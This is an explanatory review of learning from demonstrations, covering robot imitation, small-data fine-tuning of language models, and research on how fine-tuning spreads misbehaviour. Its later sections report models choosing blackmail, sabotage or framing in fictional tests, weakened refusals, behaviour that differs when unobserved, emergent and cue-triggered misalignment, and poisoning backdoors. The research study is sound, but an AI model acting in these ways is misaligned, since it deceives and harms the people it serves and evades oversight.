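De Haan and colleagues use this idea to find out which inputs a policy should ignore:

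1. Train one network with random subsets of its inputs hidden, so that it contains a policy for every subset.
2. Run a mixture of these policies and find the states where they disagree most.
3. Ask the demonstrator what to do in those states.
4. Keep the subset of inputs whose policy best matches the answers.

Thirty inputs have over a billion subsets, so the method avoids testing each one by assuming that every input contributes separately to the score. In Hopper, a one-legged hopping robot, DAgger needed tens of thousands of queries to reach a reward similar to this method's. If the demonstrator is unavailable, the learner can run the policies itself and compare their total rewards, which took tens of episodes in Hopper. Comparing rewards also worked on the Atari games, where asking the demonstrator did not.

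Both versions assume that each input stands for one distinct thing, such as the brake light. When the researchers mixed the inputs of a simple car-driving task together, the reward after expert queries fell from −140 to −165. Camera images need another network that tries to separate them into distinct factors. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that needs neither queries nor rewards. It varies the starting state to find and hide inputs that the demonstrator does not respond to. The researchers prove that, under certain assumptions, it never hides an input the demonstrator used. The method also requires separated inputs, and they tested it only on two simple control systems.

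### Choosing inputs from a causal diagram

Sometimes the demonstrator can see something that the learner cannot. In a task from *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026), a four-legged robot must get through a maze. The demonstrator knows which way the robot is facing, but the learner has only a compass that a hidden wind disturbs. In the recordings, the compass reading correlates with the demonstrator's turns. When the wind changes, a policy that relies on the compass steers the robot into walls.

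The method uses a causal diagram to select inputs whose link to the demonstrator's actions does not depend on hidden factors. Here it keeps the robot's position and joint angles and drops the compass. Tagor and colleagues then train a policy on the selected inputs with IQ-Learn or SQIL, both of which have the policy act in the environment during training. These policies reached about 90% of the demonstrator's success rate on average, while methods that used every input scored close to zero.

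Even with the misleading inputs removed, plain cloning reached only 89% of the demonstrator's success rate in a medium maze, 71% in a large one and 31% with a humanoid robot, as compounding error grew with the length of the task.

The approach assumes that the diagram is correct, that only a limited window of the past matters, and that the same relationships hold at every step. The experiments favour it because the researchers built the misleading inputs into the tasks and supplied the diagram. Anyone who could draw that diagram would already know to leave out the compass, so the method is more useful when the diagram is known but the safe set of inputs is not obvious from it.

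### What pretrained models bring

A common reply is that only networks trained from scratch fail this way. A model pretrained on millions of images and instructions should already assign a high probability to the goal of putting cans in bins and a low one to "move left". In the earlier example, pretraining would turn the 100 to 1 preference for the wrong goal into a preference for the right one.

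Some of the evidence supports this. On Lin and colleagues' water-pouring task, a policy with a pretrained image network scored 0.90 in new environments, while one with the same network trained from scratch scored 0.03. But this gap mostly shows that pretraining helps a policy process images, since a large network cannot learn general vision from a few thousand demonstrations. The policy with the pretrained network scored 0.00 when the researchers kept that network's weights fixed during training on the task.

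Better evidence comes from GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's general-purpose model, which Guo and colleagues connected to a simulated robot. After an operator took over, the model's next prompt included the robot's position before and after the correction. Two or three corrections were often enough to largely stop a given type of failure. The success rate for attaching a camera to a tripod rose from 0% to 50%. The model evidently needed very little data to infer what the operator wanted. However, the operator stepped in exactly where the model was going wrong, which made each correction informative, and the prompt also stated the task.

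The experiments with π0 are the clearest evidence against the reply. Pretraining on a large robot dataset did not stop the model from following the camera position after fine-tuning on two narrow sets of demonstrations. The policies that reached for the Coke can had learned their shortcut from the large dataset, so a policy can also learn the wrong preference during pretraining. Language models can also generalise in unintended ways after fine-tuning on narrow data, despite pretraining on far more text.

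Some ways of adding new data to a pretrained model can also discard what it learned in pretraining. Guo and colleagues kept π0.5 fixed and trained a small network to add corrections to its actions. If this network receives π0.5's action as an input, it can cancel that action and output its own, so it ends up learning the whole task from a few corrections. In a simulated task of placing a soft pad, π0.5 alone succeeded 57.5% of the time. Adding the corrections raised this to 95% when the small network did not receive π0.5's action, but lowered it to 40% when it did.

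Pretraining therefore helps most when the intended goal is ordinary, the instruction states it clearly and the model does not learn a shortcut from the new data. It makes learning harder when the intended goal is unusual. If the operator wanted every can moved to the left, a model that expects cans to go in bins would need more demonstrations, including some with the bin somewhere other than on the left.

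## Fine-tuning a language model on a small set of good demonstrations

A thousand questions with good answers can turn a pretrained language model into a usable assistant, though they could not teach an untrained network even to spell. The pretrained model can already continue many kinds of text, such as advice columns, proofs, recipes and emails, because it was trained on them. Given a question, it may produce an answer, a second question or the rest of a forum thread. The examples mostly have to show which of these continuations users want.

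The earlier regret bounds make this more precise. Suppose the model can already write in 1,000 styles and fine-tuning only has to pick one. Then log|Π| is about 7, whereas it can be in the millions for an unconstrained network. If the demonstrator is deterministic and uses one of those styles, and the total reward is at most 1, Foster and colleagues' bound guarantees regret below 0.09 after 1,000 examples, with probability at least 95%. The argument doesn't cover facts or skills the model never learned in pretraining, because choosing a style can't supply them.

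### LIMA's thousand examples

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu et al., 2023) called this idea the superficial alignment hypothesis and tested it by fine-tuning LLaMA 65B, a pretrained model from Meta, on 1,000 examples containing about 750,000 tokens. Of these, 400 came from Stack Exchange, 200 from wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit community for short fiction and 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. The researchers wrote the other 200 themselves. They chose varied questions but kept the style of the answers uniform. For example, they dropped Stack Exchange answers that were shorter than 1,200 characters or written in the first person.

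Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers with those of other models on 300 new prompts. They preferred LIMA's answers to those of a version of the same LLaMA model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples. They rated LIMA's answer at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases. The researchers also graded 50 of LIMA's answers themselves and found 25 excellent, 19 acceptable and 6 that failed to do what the prompt asked.

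Training a smaller LLaMA model on up to 16 times as many examples from the same source did not improve its answers, while filtering poor answers out of the training data raised its average grade by half a point on a six-point scale. An older version of ChatGPT did the grading, so the plateau could partly reflect limits in its ability to detect improvement.

Adding a few examples of a missing format greatly improved LIMA's conversations. Its training set had contained no dialogues, and the model failed in 15 of 42 turns when people chatted with it. After the researchers added 30 dialogues, it failed in 1 of 46, and the share of excellent turns rose from 45% to 76%. As with the robot policies, loss on held-out text was a poor guide to quality, because it rose while the answers improved. Zhou and colleagues therefore chose the final version by looking at its answers to 50 other prompts.

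Thirteen of the 1,000 examples showed the assistant declining a harmful request and explaining why. After fine-tuning, the model responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive prompts, including only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. It was more likely to respond unsafely when the intent was implicit, and in one case it suggested a drug for secretly sedating a neighbour's dog. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that an unlucky random draw or an adversarial prompt can produce a weak answer, and that good examples take a lot of effort to write.

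### What later work confirmed and corrected

Whether 1,000 examples are enough depends on the test. *LIMIT* (2023) found that models trained on LIMA's 1,000 examples beat models trained on much larger instruction datasets when GPT-4 judged the answers, but did worse on standard knowledge benchmarks such as MMLU. Models trained on 1,000 random examples from a set of 56,200 that resembled the benchmarks did as well on them as models trained on the full set. Combining 1,000 examples of each kind improved results on both the benchmarks and the GPT-4 evaluation.

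Careful selection by hand may also matter less than LIMA suggested. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models on the 1,000 examples with the longest responses from standard datasets (*Long Is More for Alignment*), and these models consistently beat those trained on examples chosen by more sophisticated methods. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* reports strong performance from examples placed in the prompt, without fine-tuning, which supports the idea that examples mainly bring out existing abilities.

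Small sets have since worked for harder tasks. Ye and colleagues (2025) reported in *LIMO* that 817 selected examples raised a model's accuracy in mathematics by 45.8 percentage points. *LIMI* (Xiao, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) then tried the approach on agents, models that use tools to complete long tasks. Four PhD students worked with GPT-5 on 78 software and research tasks, repeating each task until they succeeded. The researchers fine-tuned another model, GLM-4.5, on recordings of this work and tested it on AgencyBench, which has ten tasks of the same two kinds.

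| Data used to fine-tune GLM-4.5 | Examples | AgencyBench score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 45.1% |
| LIMI | 78 | 73.5% |
| CC-Bench recordings | 260 | 29.2% |
| Web-agent recordings | 7,610 | 36.7% |
| Code-agent recordings | 10,000 | 47.8% |

Xiao and colleagues describe the gain over the 10,000 examples as 53.7%, which is a relative figure; the absolute gain is 25.7 percentage points. The count of 78 also understates the amount of training data, because the recordings averaged 42,400 tokens each, or about 3.3 million in total, more than four times the size of LIMA's training set.

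The model improved mostly on tasks like those in the recordings. On seven other measures of coding, tool use and scientific computing, its average score rose from 42.1% to 45.6% with the same tools, and by only about one point without them. The paper's example of a user request, a Gomoku board game built in five stages, is also one of the ten AgencyBench tasks, so the training and test data may partly overlap. LIMI is good evidence that a few long, relevant recordings can outperform thousands of less relevant ones, but weaker evidence that 78 examples can make a model a better agent in general.

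### Preferring the user's examples to the model's drafts

Plain fine-tuning makes the demonstrated answer more likely but has no examples of what to avoid. DITTO, which Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*, uses the model's own drafts for this purpose. It assumes that the user's demonstrations are better than anything the model writes:

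1. Fine-tune the model briefly on the demonstrations. Keep a fixed copy of the result as a reference, π_ref.
2. Have the current policy write several drafts for each demonstrated prompt.
3. Train on pairs of texts in which one should beat the other. In 70% of pairs the demonstration beats a current draft, in 20% it beats a draft from an earlier round, and in 10% a later draft beats an earlier one.
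4. Go back to step 2 with the updated policy.

With 10 drafts per prompt and four rounds, seven demonstrations produce 280 drafts for comparison. Step 3 uses the loss from direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard method for learning from comparisons. For a prompt x, a preferred text y⁺ and a rejected text y⁻, the loss is

−log σ( α · [ log(π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x)) ] ),

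where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) and α controls how strongly the loss responds to departures from the reference.

In the example of the student who has to answer a professor about a late assignment, the student's own reply, y⁺, is two plain sentences, while the model's draft, y⁻, begins with "I hope this email finds you well." At the start, the policy and the reference are identical, so the bracket is zero and the loss is −log 0.5 = 0.69. If training then makes the student's reply four times as likely as under the reference and the draft half as likely, the bracket becomes log 4 − log 0.5 = 2.08, and with α = 0.5 the loss falls to 0.30. Halving the draft's probability again, with the probability of the student's reply unchanged, would lower the loss to 0.22, but it would not change the plain fine-tuning loss, which has no term for the draft.

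Shaikh and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B separately for each of 20 authors, using seven emails, blog posts or news articles per author. GPT-4 judged which of two methods' outputs read more like the author's own writing. Their method, DITTO, won 77.1% of its comparisons on average, and plain fine-tuning won 65.3%.

People also preferred DITTO in a study where 16 participants each supplied four emails and then compared new ones without knowing which method had written them. DITTO won 68.8% of its comparisons, plain fine-tuning won 55.5%, and GPT-4 with the participants' own prompts won 46.9%. The study was small, but the participants were judging imitations of their own style.

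Most of the benefit came from the first few demonstrations. Compared with one demonstration, three improved the win rate by 11.9% and all seven by 15.4%. The win rate dropped from 70.1% to 57.3% when all the drafts came from the start of training instead of from the updated policy. DITTO also needs a model that already follows instructions, since a handful of emails cannot teach both instruction following and a personal style.

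DITTO's assumption makes flawed demonstrations more damaging. If the student's examples always leave the date as a bracketed blank, DITTO treats every draft with the correct date as a worse answer and trains the model to produce such drafts less often.

### Learning a reward from the examples

Inverse reinforcement learning offers another way to use the model's own answers. Sun and van der Schaar (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations for LLM Alignment*, begin with what plain fine-tuning optimises. If d(y) is the demonstrators' probability of giving answer y, it minimises the forward KL divergence,

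Σ d(y) · log(d(y) / π(y)).

The forward divergence is large when the policy rarely gives an answer that the demonstrators often give. The reverse divergence, Σ π(y) · log(π(y) / d(y)), is large when the policy often gives an answer that the demonstrators rarely give. If a model can represent only the two policies below, minimizing each divergence gives a different policy.

| | Demonstrators | Policy A | Policy B |
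|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reply | 49.5% | 35% | 98% |
| Casual reply | 49.5% | 35% | 1% |
| Muddled mixture | 1% | 30% | 1% |
| Forward divergence | – | 0.31 | 1.59 |
| Reverse divergence | – | 0.78 | 0.63 |

Plain fine-tuning selects policy A, although 30% of its replies are muddled. Minimizing the reverse divergence selects policy B, whose replies are less varied but nearly always good.

Nobody knows d(y) for a human writer, so Sun and van der Schaar train a classifier to distinguish demonstrations from the model's answers. As with the importance weights for robot recordings, an ideal classifier's output gives the ratio of the two probabilities, here d/π, and reinforcement learning can use the logarithm of that ratio as a reward. The usual procedure retrains the classifier and the policy in turn, which takes a lot of compute and is unstable, so they build a reward model once and extrapolate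 from it. They report strong results on a harmlessness task and a helpfulness task. But people or a stronger model usually write the demonstrations, so the classifier may learn to recognise the writer instead of the quality of the answer.

Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Rewarding PPO*, do without a classifier. They first fine-tune the model in the ordinary way, then define the reward for an answer as

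r(x, y) = log( p_fine-tuned(y|x) / p_pretrained(y|x) ).

This reward is what an ideal classifier would compute to tell the model's answers after fine-tuning from its answers before. If fine-tuning made a courteous email 20 times as likely, the email gets a reward of log 20, or 3.0. An email that became one-fifth as likely gets −1.6. The method then continues training with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, and a penalty for moving too far from a reference model. Since the reward doesn't require an example answer, training can also use prompts that nobody has answered.

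With Mistral 7B, the method averaged 32.4 on four groups of benchmarks, compared with 30.0 for plain fine-tuning. More passes of plain fine-tuning through the data reduced the average to 24.2. But the initial fine-tuning used 326,000 examples, so the gain is weak evidence of how the method performs with a small set.

In another experiment, further fine-tuning on 9,000 answers from GPT-4, few of them mathematical, lowered the model's score on school mathematics problems from 46% to 35%, and Self-Rewarding PPO brought it back up to 41%. The method still depends on the quality of the examples, because it rewards anything that fine-tuning makes more likely, including bad habits.

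### Learning which annotators to trust

Small teams often pay several people to write the answers, and some are careless. If each question has only one answer, there is no majority to consult. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, estimate each annotator's reliability during fine-tuning. Their method applies to questions with K possible answers, and gives the probability that annotator i chooses answer y as

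βᵢ · P(y) + (1 − βᵢ) / K,

where P(y) is the language model's own probability for the answer. The reliability βᵢ is 1 for an annotator who never guesses and 0 for one who always does. Training adjusts the model and all the β values together to make the recorded answers as likely as possible. An annotator's β rises when the model, having learned from everyone, predicts that person's answers well.

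An answer's effect on the model is proportional to the estimated probability that it was not a guess, βP / (βP + (1 − β)/K). In plain fine-tuning this weight is always 1. With four possible answers, it becomes:

| Annotator's reliability | Model gives the answer 25% | Model gives the answer 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

A reliable annotator can therefore still change the model's mind, while an unreliable one barely affects it.

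On three sets of crowdsourced labels with one label per item, REALM was 2.8 to 7.7 points more accurate than plain fine-tuning, with an average gain of 4.2 points. Ghiasvand and colleagues had combined the best and worst annotators in each set, so the differences in skill were larger than in a typical team. The method made almost no difference on a fourth set, which came from trained raters of similar quality.

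With simulated errors, the average gain over plain fine-tuning was 5.0 points. The largest gain was 50 points, on questions with two options where two of the three simulated annotators chose the wrong one 90% of the time. The experiments used small models and fixed lists of answers, so they don't show how to score an email that is partly good. REALM also can't detect a mistake that all the annotators share, because the model would learn to predict the mistake and count it as evidence that the annotators are reliable.

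### Harmless examples can weaken refusals

In 2023, Qi and colleagues reported that fine-tuning on harmless data can make a chat model more likely to help with harmful requests. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, November 2026) confirms this in a larger study of 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models. The main experiments used 1,600 harmless examples for each version. In 84 of the 138 versions, the share of harmful requests that the model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points.

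The type of training data strongly affected how much fine-tuning weakened refusals. Training on Alpaca, a set of general instructions with answers, weakened them in all 21 versions of the seven main models trained with LoRA, which updates only a small number of added weights. The median increase in compliance was 22 points. Training on school mathematics problems or medical questions mostly left refusals intact. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, began explaining how to plan a bank robbery after training on Alpaca but still refused after training on mathematics.

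However, fine-tuning on mathematics can make a model less safe. It raised compliance with harmful requests by 23 to 35 points in another model, OLMo 2 13B, and *RefusalGuard* (2026) found that the same set of problems substantially reduced safety even in Llama 3.1 8B. The two studies' results for Llama may differ because they trained for different lengths of time or used different safety tests.

Cao and colleagues also tested whether the fine-tuned models could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones. They trained a simple classifier on each original model's internal activations and applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the end of the user's request, the classifier separated harmful from harmless requests as well as before in every version. At the last position before the answer, the separation fell to a median of 38% of its original size in models with weakened refusals,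 compared with 87% in the others. The information about harm was still present, but it had less influence on how the answer began.

The ambiguity described in the previous section is a likely explanation. In every example in a harmless set, the assistant does what the user asked, so the examples fit both "help with harmless requests" and "help with every request", and nothing in them favours the first. Mathematics problems look less like a request to plan a robbery, so what the model learns from them may be less likely to carry over to such a request.

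The change also happens quickly. In the runs that ended with weakened refusals, compliance rose by 22 points in total, 9 of them within the first 200 examples. Adding some refusals to the training set is an easy precaution. The 13 refusals in LIMA's training set had a useful effect, although that model had no earlier safety training to lose. The fine-tuning method in *RefusalGuard* preserved refusals much better than LoRA and remained competitive on the mathematics problems.

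### Demonstrating the reasons as well as the action

If an action fits several rules, an explanation can indicate which one the demonstrator was following. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic, May 2026) tested whether such explanations help. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 fictional situations in which it could pursue a goal through blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime, and it did so in 22% of trials.

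Fine-tuning on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant passed up similar opportunities reduced the rate only to 15%. The researchers then generated new transcripts with an added instruction, such as to respect rules and be open about uncertainty, and removed the instruction before training. The new responses more often discussed the ethical reasons for the decision, and training on them reduced the rate to about 3%. The result was similar when every dataset contained 8,000 transcripts, so the number of examples doesn't explain the difference.

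In another, smaller dataset, a user facing an ethical dilemma asks for advice, and the assistant gives a carefully reasoned answer based on Anthropic's written description of Claude's values. Training on 3 million tokens of this data reduced misaligned behaviour to about 1%, the same improvement as 85 million tokens of the first kind. It also led to better results on a broader test of alignment, even though the assistant in these examples never has to resist temptation itself.

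These results are strong evidence that the content of the answers matters, but they don't completely isolate the effect of giving reasons. The added instructions may also have changed the tone and quality of the transcripts. In the advice dataset, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the description of its values more closely. Leaving out this step raised the rate from about 1% to 19%, but the rewriting could have improved the advice as well as the explanation. Most of the experiments used Anthropic's own models and tests.

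*Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (2026) raises the more basic objection that demonstrations, and even documents explaining the norms, contain no evidence about what a model should do when nobody would notice a violation. A model that always follows a norm and one that follows it only when someone might notice could fit the training data equally well.

Developers can write examples in which the assistant believes it is unobserved, but a model might learn from them only how to behave in tests of that kind. The advice experiment shows that stated reasons can affect behaviour in situations unlike the training examples, which is evidence that the model did not learn a very narrow rule. The experiment cannot settle the objection, because the fictional dilemmas were also tests, and a capable model might recognise that.

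## When some demonstrations show misaligned behaviour

Training on carefully reasoned advice improved Claude's behaviour in situations that none of the examples described. The effects of bad examples can generalise just as widely. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on answers to 6,000 requests for Python code. Every answer contained a security flaw and gave no warning of it. Afterwards, in conversations unrelated to code, the model praised Nazis, lied and gave dangerous medical advice. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

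Their control experiments suggest that the apparent intent behind the code matters more than the code itself. Fine-tuning on secure code did not cause the effect. On the standard test questions, neither did fine-tuning on the same insecure code when users had requested it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security course. The second comparison is more informative because, according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), the secure and insecure sets share fewer than 5% of their prompts.

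### How reliably the effect occurs

GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions that Betley and colleagues picked after seeing the results, but only 6% of the time on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, therefore wrote a new test of 240 unfinished sentences. Given "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", the model DeepSeek-V3.1 added "end the friendship" after training on secure code, but described hunting the person down with a gun after training on insecure code.

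The effect appeared again in GPT-4o, but only two of 12 open models showed it in both training runs. Those two each have more than 200 billion parameters. Three others showed it in one run.

Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, fine-tuned 11 much smaller models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on wrong or unsafe advice about cars, careers or education, and all of them became misaligned. After training on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, OLMo 3 7B gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time. Some of these answers may just continue the bad advice the models were trained to give, since many of the test questions are requests for advice, such as what to do in an emergency or how to get money. The models gave misaligned answers less often to questions about their own views, which least resemble the training data.

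### How large a contaminated share it takes

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 answers, some correct and some incorrect. Misalignment became visible when 25% of the answers were subtly wrong health advice, but only at 75% for insecure code. They counted a model's answer as misaligned if it showed an intent to harm or control people or promoted something illegal or unethical.

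They also examined the model with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into many separate features. One feature, which they named the "toxic persona", responds strongly to speech by morally questionable characters. Its activity rose substantially when 5% of the examples were bad, for both code and health advice, while the misalignment score was still zero. This suggests that a clean test result can miss an effect of the bad data, though a change in a feature does not prove that the model will do harm.

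Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, tested similar mixtures in four fields. Their results section describes the effects of 10% to 25% incorrect data as insignificant, which contradicts their conclusion that performance and safety drop dramatically at 10%. Their error-free baseline was also GPT-4o without fine-tuning, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of errors from that of fine-tuning.

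### Misalignment that depends on a cue

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) confirmed in *Conditional misalignment* that a clean result can mislead. They mixed the insecure code with ordinary helpful chats in the training data, then asked the standard questions, such as how to make a quick buck, both plainly and with an added instruction to write the answer as a Python string. That instruction resembles the training data but asks for nothing harmful.

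| Share of insecure code | GPT-4o, plain | GPT-4o, code cue | GPT-4.1, plain | GPT-4.1, code cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Below 0.4% | 22.3% | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | Below 0.4% | 25.0% | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |

In conditional misalignment, a narrow cue leads the model to give harmful advice and endorse extreme views on subjects unrelated to code. Some misalignment remained under the cue when only 5% of the data was insecure code.

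These results seem to conflict with those of Wang and colleagues, who saw visible misalignment at 75% insecure code. The two studies used different tests and graders, but the difference in their good examples probably matters more. Wang and colleagues used secure code, so a request gave little sign of whether a good or bad answer would follow. Dubiński and colleagues used chats, so the presence of code perfectly predicted a bad answer.

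A model can lower its training loss by learning such a cue. Suppose 20% of the answers are bad. A model that cannot tell which requests get bad answers does best by giving one 20% of the time, for an average log loss of 0.50. A model that uses the cue can reduce this loss to zero. The robot policies that followed the camera position instead of the instruction learned a similar shortcut.

Even when good and bad demonstrations are of the same kind, a model can learn from a feature that distinguishes them. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes in which every fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient and every other dish was safe. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, the model gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

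A model can learn to link misaligned behaviour to a cue even without good examples for contrast. In *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, Saxena (2026) trained three open models on 1,247 harmful medical answers. Every prompt ended with a request to put the answer between two particular tags. The models gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 12.2% to 22.8% of the time with that request, and 0.0% to 1.0% of the time without it. The cue does not have to match exactly, since one model still gave misaligned answers 11.2% of the time when the request was reworded, down from 21.8%. The separation was weaker for risky financial advice, where 6% to 16% of answers were misaligned without the cue.

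### The persona account

Wang and colleagues propose an explanation for why narrow examples have broad effects. During pretraining, a model learns to imitate many kinds of character, including malicious ones. Fine-tuning on bad advice can lower the loss by strengthening one of these malicious characters. That character also has views on women, money and power, so the model's answers on other topics change too.

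They tested this by adding the toxic persona feature to the original GPT-4o's internal activity, which made the model misaligned. Subtracting it from the misaligned versions made them less misaligned. They could also use the feature to distinguish every misaligned model they examined from every aligned one. They also used reinforcement learning to reward o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning, for incorrect answers. Its reasoning sometimes mentioned taking on another identity, such as a "bad boy" persona.

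A simplified calculation shows how this could produce a threshold. Suppose the model begins with odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of a helpful character over a malicious one. The helpful character gives bad advice 1% of the time and the malicious one 50%. Each bad example then multiplies the odds of the malicious character by 0.50/0.01 = 50, so two are enough to make it the more likely of the two. Each good example multiplies those odds by 0.50/0.99, or about 0.505. If a share p of the examples is bad, the malicious character gains on average when

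50^p · 0.505^(1−p) > 1,

which holds for p above about 15%. Below that share, adding more of the same mixture makes the malicious character less likely, however many bad examples the mixture contains.

Suppose instead that the model keeps separate odds for requests that involve code, and every code example is bad. Good chats then don't lower the odds of the malicious character on those requests, so only the number of bad code examples matters. The odds are again only an analogy and the figures are invented, but the calculation shows how visible misalignment could depend on the share of bad examples while conditional misalignment depends on their number.

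### Share and number of bad examples

Most mixture experiments cannot test that idea because they fix the size of the dataset. When Wang and colleagues raised the share of bad examples from 5% to 25%, they also raised the number from 300 to 1,500. A few experiments vary only the share or only the number.

| Experiment | Bad examples | Good examples | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and colleagues, career advice | 59, 295 or 5,900 | None | Little misalignment with 59, about the full effect with 295 |
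| Saxena, medical advice with a cue | 1,247 | None | 12.2% to 22.8% misaligned with the cue |
| Saxena, same advice | 1,247 | 423 | 11.8% to 21.8% misaligned with the cue |

Training on 59 examples had little effect partly because the model made only about four updates. When Paulo and colleagues repeated the 59 most influential examples until the number of updates matched the full run, most of the misalignment returned. The 59 least influential examples still had almost no effect.

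About 300 bad examples are therefore enough to cause misalignment on their own, whereas 300 among 6,000 produced no visible misalignment in Wang and colleagues' test. This comparison is loose because the models and graders differed. In a closer comparison by Dubiński and colleagues, training on a mixture with 10% insecure code produced no misaligned answers to the plain questions, although Betley and colleagues had detected misalignment after training on a similar amount of insecure code alone. Dilution seems to suppress visible misalignment.

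Saxena concludes that mixing in good data plays no role in creating the cue, but the experiment is a weak test of dilution because three quarters of the data was still harmful even with all 423 good examples included.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, varied the amount of clean data much more widely. They studied backdoors, which are unwanted behaviours that an attacker ties to a trigger phrase by planting documents in the training data. A near-constant number of poisoned documents was enough to create a backdoor, even as the amount of clean data grew. In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. The researchers chose specific behaviours, so the result does not show that the same number would cause broad misalignment. But it fits the idea that clean data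 elsewhere offers little protection against behaviour tied to a cue.

A small share of bad examples is therefore not very reassuring in a large dataset. If 2% of 100,000 examples are bad, the model trains on 2,000 of them, and they may well share some feature. A study could settle the question by holding the number of bad examples fixed, varying the number of good ones widely, and testing for broad misalignment with and without a cue, but none of these studies does all three.

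### Examples that look harmless

Deleting harmful answers works if a filter can recognise them. When Paulo and colleagues mixed good and bad advice in equal amounts, WildGuard, an existing safety classifier, distinguished them almost perfectly. But a systematic error in a robot dataset can escape a filter because it looks normal, and similar cases occur in text.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on responses expressing unusual tastes in art, music and literature, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. The model became broadly misaligned, while a version trained on popular tastes did not. Neither dataset contains harmful content for a filter to remove.

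In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 90 questions whose answers fit Adolf Hitler's biography, such as Wagner for a favourite composer. Each answer is harmless by itself, and the pattern appears only across the whole set. The questions all asked for answers in a particular format and made up only 2.9% of the data, alongside 3,000 ordinary examples. The model behaved normally until a prompt requested that format, and then it sometimes claimed to be Hitler and became broadly misaligned.

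### Traits passed on through filtered data

Sometimes even reading every example would not reveal the problem. Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model can pass a preference to another model through lists of numbers, an effect they named subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment as follows:

1. Instruct a teacher model to love an animal, such as cats.
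2. Ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
3. Delete every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators, leaving 10,000 examples.
4. Fine-tune a student model on them without the instruction about the animal.
5. Ask the student for its favourite animal.

A student model trained on digits generated by a teacher model sometimes names the teacher's favourite as its own. The signal seems to lie in the digits where the two models would choose differently, because the effect disappears when training ignores those positions. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that the effect is most consistent when both models derive from the same original. Cloud and colleagues found that misalignment can also pass between models.

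Nief and colleagues argue that the effect is fragile. It depends on the rank r of the correction that LoRA adds to an original weight matrix W₀:

W = W₀ + (α/r) · BA.

Here B has r columns, A has r rows and α sets the size of the correction. The rank r limits how many independent directions the correction can use. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, rank 8 means training about 65,500 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The original Qwen 2.5 7B mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. Student models whose teacher favoured wolves mentioned them in 20.8% at rank 8, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512, and training all the weights removed the effect.

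The rank 32 student also needed the system prompt it had seen in training, and its rate fell from 50.4% to 12.9% without it. These limits make subliminal learning an unreliable way to transmit a trait, but it still matters because LoRA is a common method and developers usually keep the same system prompt. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect reliably with OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose method is not public. A team that trains a model on answers from a related model should therefore check the teacher's behaviour as well as its answers.

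### What the persona account leaves unexplained

The persona account explains why bad advice about cars can change a model's politics, but it does not predict which examples have the largest effect. Paulo and colleagues ranked the 5,900 examples of bad career advice by influence score, as CUPID does for robot demonstrations. Removing a random fifth hardly changed the misalignment rate of 45%. Removing the most influential fifth lowered it to about 40%, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%. The influential examples tended to be more overconfident and more clearly wrong, but those qualities explained only part of the ranking. Rankings from one model also worked less well on another.

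Wang and colleagues found ten features that control misalignment, several of them related to sarcasm, and different datasets activated different combinations. Models trained on insecure code more often mentioned a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice more often gave users harmful suggestions. No single feature reproduced the full pattern of any fine-tuned model, so a single malicious character is too simple an explanation.

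It is also unclear why a model adopts a broadly malicious character when it could learn the narrower rule "give bad advice about cars". Tan and colleagues suggest that the model detects malice in the data, but it is hard to see malice in examples that express a fondness for recorder solos. Those examples might instead strengthen a contrarian character, although nobody has shown that they do.

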